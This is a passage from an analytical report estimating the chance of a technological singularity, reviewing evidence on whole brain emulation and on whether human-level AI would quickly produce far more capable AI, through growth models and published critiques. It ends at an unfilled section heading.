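Copying a brain into a computer takes five stages. First, a technician preserves the brain's structure with chemicals. Second, she cuts the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and scans each one, usually with an electron microscope. Third, software lines up the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice, while people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the synapses through which they signal to each other. Fourth, modellers give each neuron and synapse a rule for how it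 responds to signals, ideally tuned to recordings from the living brain. Finally, a computer runs the model, connected to a simulated or robotic body.

The aim is emulation, which is stricter than simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a woman's diary. It might imitate her style and opinions very well, but if a friend asked about a childhood holiday that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably generate a made-up answer. An emulation would reproduce the processes in her brain that produced the diary, so it would remember the holiday or report that it couldn't.

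Researchers don't know how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, most people at the workshop chose levels 4 to 6.

| Level | What the model tracks | Storage | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | When each neuron fires and the state of each synapse | 8,000 terabytes | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
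| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10,000 terabytes | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of many chemicals | 1 million terabytes | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |

The years are for processing power, which they expected to take longer than storage. The first year in each pair assumes that computing improves as fast as supercomputers had been improving, and the second assumes the slower pace of ordinary computers. The level 5 figure of 10^22 operations per second comes from dividing the brain's neurons into 10^15 small compartments, each needing about 1,000 operations per time step, with 10,000 steps per second.

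The first supercomputer to exceed 10^18 operations a second did so in 2022, only three years after the optimistic date for level 4, but it cost about $600 million. Misjudging which level is needed matters far more than misjudging computer prices, because level 5 requires 10,000 times as much computation as level 4.

All of this assumes that a brain can be modeled at some level without tracking everything smaller, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers have such a level. A programmer can predict what a computer will do without tracking the electric currents in its circuits, because small variations in current don't change the ones and zeros. Turbulent water has no such level, because small eddies affect large ones. If brains are like turbulent water, a model that leaves out the smallest parts will go wrong, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would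 then be infeasible. Tracking single molecules would take 10^43 operations a second, a speed that computers don't reach until 2111 even in their optimistic projection.

### Reasons to think it can't work

The science journalist John Horgan argued against uploading in *The Consciousness Conundrum*, a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum. He wrote that nobody knows the neural code, the rules by which the electrical pulses of neurons represent perceptions, memories and decisions. Without it, the data from a brain scan might be unreadable, like files in an unknown format.

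Sandberg and Bostrom argue that engineers could run a brain without understanding how it thinks, as long as they had its parts, its connections and the rule for how each part changes from moment to moment. Similarly, a person can copy a disk without being able to read its files. If they are right, uploading also avoids the complexity brake of Allen and Greaves, who thought that human-level software would have to wait for a theory of the mind.

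Horgan's objection still has some force, because researchers don't know all those local rules either. An electron microscope shows where a synapse is but reveals little about its receptors or the proteins that affect its strength. Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring what neurons do from what they look like is an unsolved problem.

It is also uncertain where the brain stores memories. Poo, Pignatelli and colleagues (2016), in *What is memory?*, called the mechanism of memory one of biology's great unsolved problems, although they claimed a clear consensus that memories are stored in particular groups of synapses. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, thought most studies supported a role for synapses but conclusive evidence was still missing.

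Horgan also quoted Gerald Edelman, a Nobel laureate who had moved from immunology to neuroscience. Edelman objected that every brain is unique and changes constantly with experience, so the same stimulus never produces exactly the same response twice.

He was right that each brain is unique, even among insects. Schlegel and colleagues (2024), in *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, compared the wiring of two fruit flies. In a region flies need for learning, one fly had almost twice as many neurons of the most common type as the other. But this is a reason to scan the particular brain one wants to copy, which is what uploading proposes. Uniqueness also matters less for a singularity than for someone who hopes to live forever. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation of a particular person from a "species generic" one, which would behave and learn like a human being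 without matching anyone. A generic emulation that could learn engineering would be enough to speed up engineering.

Constant change is a more serious difficulty, because a scan captures one moment. The best evidence that one moment might be enough comes from surgery. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, point out that surgeons sometimes cool patients so deeply that brain activity stops, yet the patients keep their long-term memories. Lasting structures must therefore hold those memories, at least in large part. As for responses that never repeat, an emulation only has to stay within the range of things the original brain might have done, rather than predict exactly what it would have done next, since brains are noisy too.

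In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), Scott Aaronson considered uploading compatible with all known physics and thought it might happen if humanity survived long enough, but he wasn't convinced it would happen before 2045, or even before 2300. His work in theoretical computer science had taught him to distrust estimates for problems when nobody can solve even the easier parts. He also thought that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way that it was the wrong goal. He couldn't say what would make uploading look foolish, but he thought a lack of known objections was weak evidence about something centuries off.

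Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was treating ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that powered flight had looked fifty years off or impossible even when it was five years off. This argument applies less well to uploading, because researchers can compare the number of neurons they have mapped with the number they need. Aaronson had guessed that AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", and in 2022 he went to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

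### When the copy isn't you

Many objections to uploading are about survival. Scanning destroys the brain, so if the chip designer were uploaded, she would be biologically dead, and a program would believe that it was her. Some philosophers would say that she had survived, while others would say that someone else now had her memories. The program might also have no experiences at all.

Whether the copy is still the same person doesn't affect the probability of a singularity, except by discouraging volunteers or funders. As with Searle's Chinese room, the probability depends on what the system can do, such as how well the copy designs chips, so an argument that the copy wouldn't work is a reason to lower it. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise include reproducing the behaviour, memories and skills of a particular brain among their criteria for a successful emulation, but they put consciousness and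 personal identity in separate categories that they don't try to settle.

Charles Stross, whose doubts about AI are described in the previous section, did not think uploading was obviously impossible. In the same 2011 essay, he predicted that it would cause a fiercer religious fight than abortion, because a working upload would contradict the belief in an immortal soul and the hope of meeting dead relatives in heaven. This could easily lead to bans. But since programs can be copied, one volunteer in a permissive country might be enough to get around them, so bans would probably delay uploading more than prevent it.

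Stross also suspected that the body would be harder to reproduce than the mind, since people did not evolve to live without one. Sandberg and Bostrom disagreed because they thought existing computers could simulate an adequate body, though a new emulation might need time to learn to walk in it.

### What researchers have mapped so far

| Animal | Neurons | Connectome |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete, 1986 |
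| Fruit fly | 139,255 | Complete, 2024 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | About one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 2025 |
| Human | about 86 billion | Small fragments |

Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped the whole brain of a female fruit fly, including 54.5 million synapses. Software did the first tracing, which laboratories around the world and citizen scientists then corrected.

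Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the fly's wiring into a working model. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses charge, and fires if the total passes a threshold. The only data about the fly's neurons in the model are which ones connect and which chemical each one uses to signal. Even so, by switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the researchers could predict which neurons respond to taste in real flies and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They confirmed other predictions by using light to activate neurons in living flies. The model was also accurate for the circuit flies use to groom their antennae.

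This is good evidence that wiring alone determines a surprising amount of behaviour. But feeding and grooming are instincts that all fruit flies share. Nobody has shown that a model built from one fly's brain retains what that fly had learned, which would be a much better test of uploading.

Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, recorded from about 75,000 of a mouse's neurons while showing it film clips and other videos. They then mapped the structure of the same piece of its brain, which held more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. In 1979 Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had used almost exactly this project as his example of asking for the impossible. The team cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices over twelve days, then used five microscopes for about six months to produce two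 petabytes of images. So far people have checked only some of the mapped neurons for errors.

A human brain is roughly 1.2 million times larger than that piece of cortex. At the same rate, the five microscopes would need about 600,000 years to image it, and the images would fill more than two billion terabytes. More and faster microscopes would help, but current capacity is still far short of what a whole brain requires.

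Correcting the tracing may cost more than the imaging. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and having people check the results would cost $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At $100 each, mapping the neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the same group's findings, uses a budget of $100 billion for a human brain, or about $1.20 per neuron, and shows costs heading towards $1 by 2030. That would be a hundredfold fall in about five years, whereas the previous fall of about 165-fold took nearly forty. At the earlier average pace, the cost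 would reach $1.20 around 2060. Mammalian neurons should also be harder to trace than those of a fish larva because they are larger and more complicated.

Even a perfect connectome would leave out much of what a modeller needs. No method has yet recorded every pulse from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the roundworm, which has about 300. Forty years after the worm's wiring was first mapped, models can reproduce some of its behaviours, but nobody has completely emulated it. One neuroscientist at MIT's McGovern Institute concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain, and wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings from whole animals as they behave. His colleague Ila Fiete is more optimistic and thinks even transferring consciousness could be possible.

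Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so more money and people might speed up progress. AI is also doing more of the tracing, which is a large part of why costs have fallen.

### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had presented work at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons are connected and how strongly.

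The survey then asked about a brain preserved under ideal conditions, using a method that fixes its structure chemically before cooling it for storage. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that such a brain would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, though answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median chance that an emulation with the original's memories could in theory be created from such a brain was 40%, and 62% if researchers had also recorded the activity of its cells during life.

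Respondents also gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of a species.

| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

If the chance of uploading a human mind rises evenly between 2075 and 2125, it reaches about 30% by 2100. The median neuroscientist surveyed would therefore consider uploading by then unlikely, but far from impossible.

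The dates deserve some scepticism. Someone who gives emulation a 62% chance of being possible even in theory can't also be 90% confident that a human emulation will exist by 2200, unless she expects another method to succeed. The two medians may come from different people, but some respondents probably answered the question about dates as if only the timing were in doubt.

Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the others responded. The invitations mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasm for uploading probably didn't affect who replied. But the researchers are not neutral. Emil Kendziorra belongs to the European Biostasis Foundation, which works on preserving people after death, and Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing that society should abolish death.

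Critics often suspect that people predict uploading because they hope to escape death. In 1993 the MIT computer scientist Pattie Maes listed colleagues who had publicly predicted it and found that their dates matched the years in which they would turn seventy, so each expected the technology to arrive just in time for them to benefit. Kevin Kelly later turned this into the "Maes–Garreau law", which holds that people place hopeful predictions about technology at the latest date that still falls within their own lives. The law is also named after Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed something similar.

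Kelly's evidence was anecdotal. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea in 2012 with 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and found no such pattern. Many of the dates fell well before or well after the end of the predictor's expected life. Their test covered only predictions about AI, so Maes could still have been right about her colleagues and uploading. But the neuroscientists' median date of 2125 doesn't fit the law, since hardly any of them can expect to be alive then. Even if every early enthusiast had chosen a date out of fear of death, that would be a reason to ignore the dates, but it wouldn't be evidence about whether uploading can work.

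### Two routes to a singularity

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance this century to a singularity that comes from AI people have designed, and a 1% chance to one that comes from uploading. An upload that works as well as a person counts as human-level AI here, so both routes fit the definition of a singularity. If the routes are independent, there is no singularity only if both fail, so the total is

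1 − (0.95 × 0.99) = 5.95%.

If she then becomes certain that uploading is impossible, the total falls to 5%. Doubts about uploading can remove only the probability it added, so they can't bring her total below 1%.

This holds even if the routes aren't independent. If uploading could succeed only in futures where designed AI also led to a singularity, the total would be 5%. If the two could never both happen, it would be 6%. The true relationship is probably more complicated, since a nuclear war could block both routes. Better AI also makes it cheaper to trace neurons and could eventually make uploading work, though by then a singularity might already have happened without uploading.

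That last possibility is the main reason to give the uploading route much less than the 30% implied by the survey. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a human emulation by 2100, a 10% chance that it would arrive before designed AI had made it unnecessary, and a one in three chance that it would then lead to a singularity this century. Multiplying these gives 1%. The chance of an emulation leading to a singularity could be higher if emulations ran very fast. Aaronson doubted that any machine could be as far beyond human understanding as people are beyond dogs, because all computers past a certain threshold can simulate one another, though at different speeds. But he granted that a person who thought ten thousand times faster than usual would be impressive. At that speed, forty years of thinking would take about a day and a half.

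Uploading could still determine the answer for someone who thinks designed AI is very unlikely to lead to a singularity. She might think, for example, that people will never understand intelligence well enough to design it but could copy it without understanding it. If she gives designed AI a 0.5% chance of leading to a singularity and uploading 1%, her total is about 1.5%, and ruling out uploading would put her below Tegmark's 1% threshold. Someone who already gives designed AI more than 1% stays above the threshold even if she accepts Horgan's and Edelman's arguments.

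## Would machines as capable as people soon build far more capable ones?

A thousand copies of a talented chip designer, or human-level AIs designed by engineers, would lead to a singularity only if they soon produced something far more capable than themselves. Good thought an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. The philosopher David Chalmers later rewrote Good's reasoning as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

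### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the cleverest person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

| Premise | How soon | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| There will be AI | Within centuries | The brain is a machine that engineers could emulate, and evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight |
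| If there is AI, there will be AI+ | Within decades | Engineers can usually improve a program or a learning method soon after they invent it |
| If there is AI+, there will be AI++ | Within decades | A better designer can design a still better designer |

These periods are deliberately cautious, and Chalmers thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the last two steps. He gave only one probability, "somewhere over one-half" for human-level AI before 2100. He gave none for the later steps, which are the ones that matter for p(S|H).

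Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A defeater could be a disaster, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers thought a lack of interest or a ban was the most likely. But when he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not block such research, because a foreign power might then develop the AI first. If better AI proves too hard to design, the argument is wrong, because that difficulty doesn't count as a defeater.

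The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can improve the method enough to reliably produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning looks much easier to extend, because engineers can improve the algorithm or train the model for longer.

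The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, fifty generations multiply intelligence by about 117. But if each gain is half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on), intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point, however many generations there are.

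Chalmers defended the thesis briefly, arguing that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. He also admitted that greater skill at programming might not bring greater skill at science, war or making peace, in which case an explosion in one ability could change the world little.

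In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 articles that a journal had published in response. One was by the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who objected that a series of shrinking improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument requires every improvement to be at least a certain size. That is logically correct, but it leaves open whether improvements of that size will continue. Chalmers agreed that the prospects for a singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it.

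He also repeated a parody of the argument that he heard from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" could teach people to be even better teachers, who could do the same in turn, so there should be a teaching explosion, but none has happened. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit what they can learn. Good's argument could fail in the same way, so it needs evidence about how hard each improvement in AI is.

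### When growth speeds up and when it slows

The simplest calculation leaves that difficulty out. Chalmers quotes a version that Yudkowsky made in 1996. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of work and that human-level AIs do the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

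Economists use a model of research that allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given computer, and R the amount of research effort. Then

dS/dt = k·R^λ·S^(1−β).

The returns to effort, λ, show how much faster progress becomes with more research. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress, and if researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The other parameter, β, shows how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves. While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Research effort is then proportional to S, and the equation becomes

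dS/dt = k·S^(1+λ−β).

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The last column below assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times | 2.9 years |
| 0 | the same | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times | 10 years |
| −1 | 2 times | about 510 years |

With λ − β = 0.2, all the doublings together take 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times as long as the first, so the equation gives infinite S in less than four years. This growth would eventually stop, because a given computer can perform only so many operations and every task requires some minimum amount of computation. The equation doesn't show whether it would stop slightly above human ability or far above it.

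With λ − β = −0.2, growth slows but never stops, and software still improves a thousandfold in ten years. So the sign of λ − β determines whether there is an explosion in the strict sense, but the speed of the first doubling also matters a great deal. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, software would improve a thousandfold in under two years, even with growth slowing.

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam had argued in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that the problem was far harder than this. He compared designing intelligence with simulating molecules, where even the fastest and crudest methods need four times the computation for twice as many particles. If designing intelligence is like this, he calculated, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage only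 another 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking, so intelligence would level off at double that of the first AI.

His assumption implies that there would be no takeoff, but it doesn't imply a ceiling. In his calculation, each gain depends on the size of the previous one, so a designer no cleverer than its own designers would make no progress. But human engineers improve AI every year without becoming cleverer. If instead reaching level S takes S² units of work in total, and a system at level S does S units of work a year (the λ − β = −1 row of the table), intelligence rises by the same amount every year. That is far too slow for an explosion, but it has no ceiling.

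Naam's real-world example is Intel, whose chips help tens of thousands of engineers design better chips. This loop has run for decades without getting faster. But better chips did not make Intel's engineers cleverer or more numerous, so human work remained a large part of every cycle. Human-level AI would remove that limit. Naam's better point is that a single machine slightly cleverer than any person would still be much less capable than all the people who created it and its hardware. It would need many copies, or much greater speed, to match them.

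### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may reach human-level intelligence. But he gives five reasons for rejecting the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than ours.

His first argument is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. If intelligence grew 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Many supporters of the hypothesis expect much faster growth, and that growth would have to be sustained. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model that fitted the data well implied that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth has since slowed, and the population is now a little over 8 billion.

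The second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new American drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15%. Replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't prevent this, because the remaining ideas would be just as hard to find.

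Third, one bottleneck can limit the speed of a whole process. If engineers eliminate nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time, it runs only ten times faster, because the last tenth still takes as long as before. New hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can suddenly build a thousand times faster.

Fourth, hardware has physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, densely packed circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Engineers may find a way around each limit, but the search takes time.

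The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvement.

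This last argument depends partly on how ability is measured. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had noted more generally that any measure of intelligence on which his argument works can be replaced by a logarithmic one on which it fails. The choice of scale doesn't explain the weather and protein results, though, and they are a good reason not to assume that software a thousand times more efficient is a thousand times more intelligent, or even ten times.

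The bottleneck argument is also weaker than it seems when the question is whether a singularity is possible at all. Research that ran only ten times faster would still fit fifty years of progress into five years.

### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then argues that the leading defences of the hypothesis are too weak to overcome these doubts. Chalmers's example of Turing comes from a single moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that improvements will stay proportionate through many rounds. Chalmers also equates intelligence with skill at design, though some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and did not invent the computer. Both criticisms seem right. They leave the proportionality thesis with almost no evidence, though they don't show that it is false.

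Nick Bostrom gives a more detailed argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He says the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort applied to improving it, which he calls optimization power, divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort each further unit of intelligence takes. He gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low once machines approach human level. Three are that engineers could quickly improve the first brain emulation, that an AI could read the whole Library of Congress, and that faster hardware would help. Thorstad accepts all three but sees no reason why any of them would keep an explosion going. He adds that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might be enough, or that a system might start improving rapidly once its general reasoning was good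 enough. Thorstad thinks these suggestions merely restate the hypothesis.

For his fastest scenario, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, falls as intelligence rises. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He bases the assumption on the claim that capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that keeping chips improving at the same pace took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, so recalcitrance was rising. This is Thorstad's strongest criticism, because it removes the only historical evidence for Bostrom's assumption.

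### Can growth explode while ideas get harder to find?

However, the same history of chips shows why an explosion isn't ruled out just because ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, chips doubled in capacity about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. So each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings of capacity, even though each doubling of capacity took more work than the last. If chips could have done the research, their labour would have grown much faster than the difficulty. In the growth model, the returns to effort would have been about five times β, and an explosion requires only that they exceed β.

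Progress in real chips couldn't have exploded in this way, because chips require factories as well as ideas. But the calculation shows that falling research productivity, as in the drug and crop figures, isn't enough by itself to rule out an explosion, because research effort could grow quickly enough to make up for it.

Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI made this objection in an online discussion of Harris (2024), *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*. He cited Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which shows that standard models of economic growth can produce explosive growth despite strong diminishing returns. This requires that AI can replace most human labour and that extra output pays for more AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu found explosive growth plausible on these assumptions but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted.

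Thorstad answered that he had never claimed diminishing returns were decisive. He said that anyone can overcome them by assuming faster growth elsewhere, but that nobody had given a strong argument for that assumption. He added that his paper was about intelligence, while Sevilla's models were about the economy. Another participant, Matthew Barnett, doubted that the two could be separated so easily, since technology is the main cause of long-run economic growth.

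Thorstad is right that a model that allows an explosion isn't evidence that one will happen. But the model does weaken his second reason for doubt, which now supports scepticism only for someone who also has evidence that λ is smaller than β. A reader of another *Summary* of the paper made a more useful point, that the best arguments don't need a measure of intelligence. If AI makes research labour cheap quickly enough, machines could do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people, and that would matter enormously even if no single machine were orders of magnitude cleverer than a person.

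*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI is improving much faster. It estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has been growing about 4.5-fold a year, that better algorithms reduce the computation needed by a further factor of about three, and that improvements made after the main training are worth another factor of three. Together these are equivalent to more than a thirtyfold annual increase in training computation. If anything like this continues when AI can replace human researchers, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

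Their argument relies less on AI improving itself, because much of the growth comes from companies buying more computers. But it assumes that more computation will keep producing useful research, which Thorstad questions in his fifth reason, and that companies can keep paying for such increases. A thirtyfold rise every year can't last long, because part of it requires more chips and electricity.

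### Estimates of the returns to software research

The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles once. If AI does all the research and research effort is proportional to S, growth accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho of Epoch AI estimated r from past software in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024). For the chess program Stockfish, their best-documented example, they got about 0.8, which implies that growth slows. Their estimates for other kinds of software, such as computer vision, were mostly above 1, which implies that growth accelerates, but these were much less certain.

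Tom Davidson, who earlier used the record of failed attempts to estimate a 20% chance of human-level AI this century, now works at Forethought, a research organization in Oxford. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he and Tom Houlden modelled what would happen if AI could fully automate AI research while the amount of hardware stayed the same. They used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on about 1.2. Running the model many times with different inputs gave about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. They acknowledge that several of the inputs are guesses, including how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

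The estimates of r vary so much partly because the data are poor. Nobody knows exactly how many people worked on computer vision each year, or how good they were. Measures of progress also differ. Software that does an old task with half the computation has doubled in efficiency, but it is hard to say how many doublings a new ability is worth. Companies also increased their staff and computing power together, so it is hard to tell which caused the progress.

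Many copies of an AI researcher may not be as productive as the model assumes. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which Davidson and a co-author wrote in answer to critics such as Thorstad, treats research effort as roughly proportional to the computation available. A reader objected that copies of an AI are identical, while each human researcher brings new ideas, training and experience. Davidson's co-author imagined duplicating a talented engineer and replied that the copies could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring people eventually has to accept weaker candidates. The reader agreed that a few copies would be about as useful as the same number of new colleagues, but expected the benefit to fall as the copies multiplied, because they would all share the engineer's blind spots. The co-author's reply probably holds for a few copies, but the reader's objection becomes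 stronger as the number grows. A company would also have more than one model to copy and could train the copies differently, which would make them less alike.

### Would a shortage of computers stop it?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Suppose research depends equally on researchers and computing power, and doubling both doubles research effort. Doubling the researchers alone then multiplies effort by only √2. This halves the effective r, so Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2 becomes 0.6, and growth slows instead of accelerating.

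The answer changes again if better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Doubling efficiency would then allow twice as many experiments on the same chips, and r would go back to 1.2. Davidson has argued that this happens, and that good researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. A sceptic can reply that some ideas work on small models but fail on large ones, so the experiments that matter must grow with the models.

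In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. If it is 1 or more, enough extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computers. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of computers limits how much extra researchers can speed up research. In a standard formula that starts with equal weight on both inputs, even unlimited researchers can speed up research only twofold if the elasticity is 0.5, but sixteenfold if it is 0.8.

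In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6, which would mean researchers can replace computers quite easily. They then adjusted for the growing size of the leading models by measuring computing power as the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. The estimate fell to about zero, which would mean extra researchers are nearly useless without more computers.

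The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are good enough. The data are also very limited, covering only four companies and about ten years. All the estimates come from a period when human researchers chose the experiments, so they may be a poor guide to AI that can do the work of thousands of people in a day.

A participant in the discussion of Harris's summary thought that people exaggerate such bottlenecks, because engineers can often replace one scarce input with another. If data run short, for example, they can use computing power to produce more, and if algorithms stop improving, they can train larger models. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that any single shortage would stop progress. It is less persuasive for a shortage of computing power, because every remedy the participant proposed uses either more computing power or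 better algorithms, which researchers have to test on computers.

### Does any of this support one percent?

If the chance of human-level AI this century is 80%, as the LEAP experts estimate, p(S|H) has to be below 1.25% for the chance of a singularity to stay below 1%. Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis improbable and thinks it should be uncontroversial that it is false, but he gives no number. Someone could agree with him and still be above that limit. For example, someone who is 90% sure that his objections would prevent a singularity, and gives one a 30% chance if they would not, has a p(S|H) of 3%. She would have to be about 96% sure to get below 1.25%.

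It is hard to be that sure when published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1 and the only direct estimates of the computing bottleneck contradict each other. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of a 20% chance of ten years' progress in one year may well be too high. If it were ten times too high, the correct figure would be 2%. But such a jump would count as a singularity only if it also carried machines far beyond human level and transformed the world.

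Thorstad also argues against something more extreme than the singularity as this report defines it. He disputes that machines will exceed people in intelligence by orders of magnitude, and he discusses growth that approaches infinity. A system that was far better than the best scientists and engineers at nearly all their work, and that appeared three or four years after human-level AI, would meet this report's definition if it changed the world. It might not need to be even one order of magnitude more intelligent than people, and it is unclear whether such a difference can be defined. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar view, that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but that self-improvement could credibly cause changes important for safety in a short time.

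Most of this evidence supports scepticism about how fast superintelligence would appear. It is strong evidence against superintelligence appearing within days, moderate evidence against its appearing within a year or two, and much weaker evidence against its appearing within five years. In the growth model, five years could be enough even if λ is slightly smaller than β, as long as the first doublings are quick.

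A better argument for 1% would show that human ability is close to the highest level that machines can reach. Chalmers thought this would be a surprising coincidence, because evolution produced human intelligence only recently and there was no reason for it to stop near a limit. One participant in the discussion of Harris's summary said that people must be close to the stupidest creatures that could design something smarter than themselves. Machines are already far better than people at chess and Go, and their progress in both games didn't slow down near the human level. This suggests that the human level isn't a natural stopping point, but it is weak evidence about how quickly machines could pass people in science, because most research lacks the exact rules and instant results of those games.

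## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

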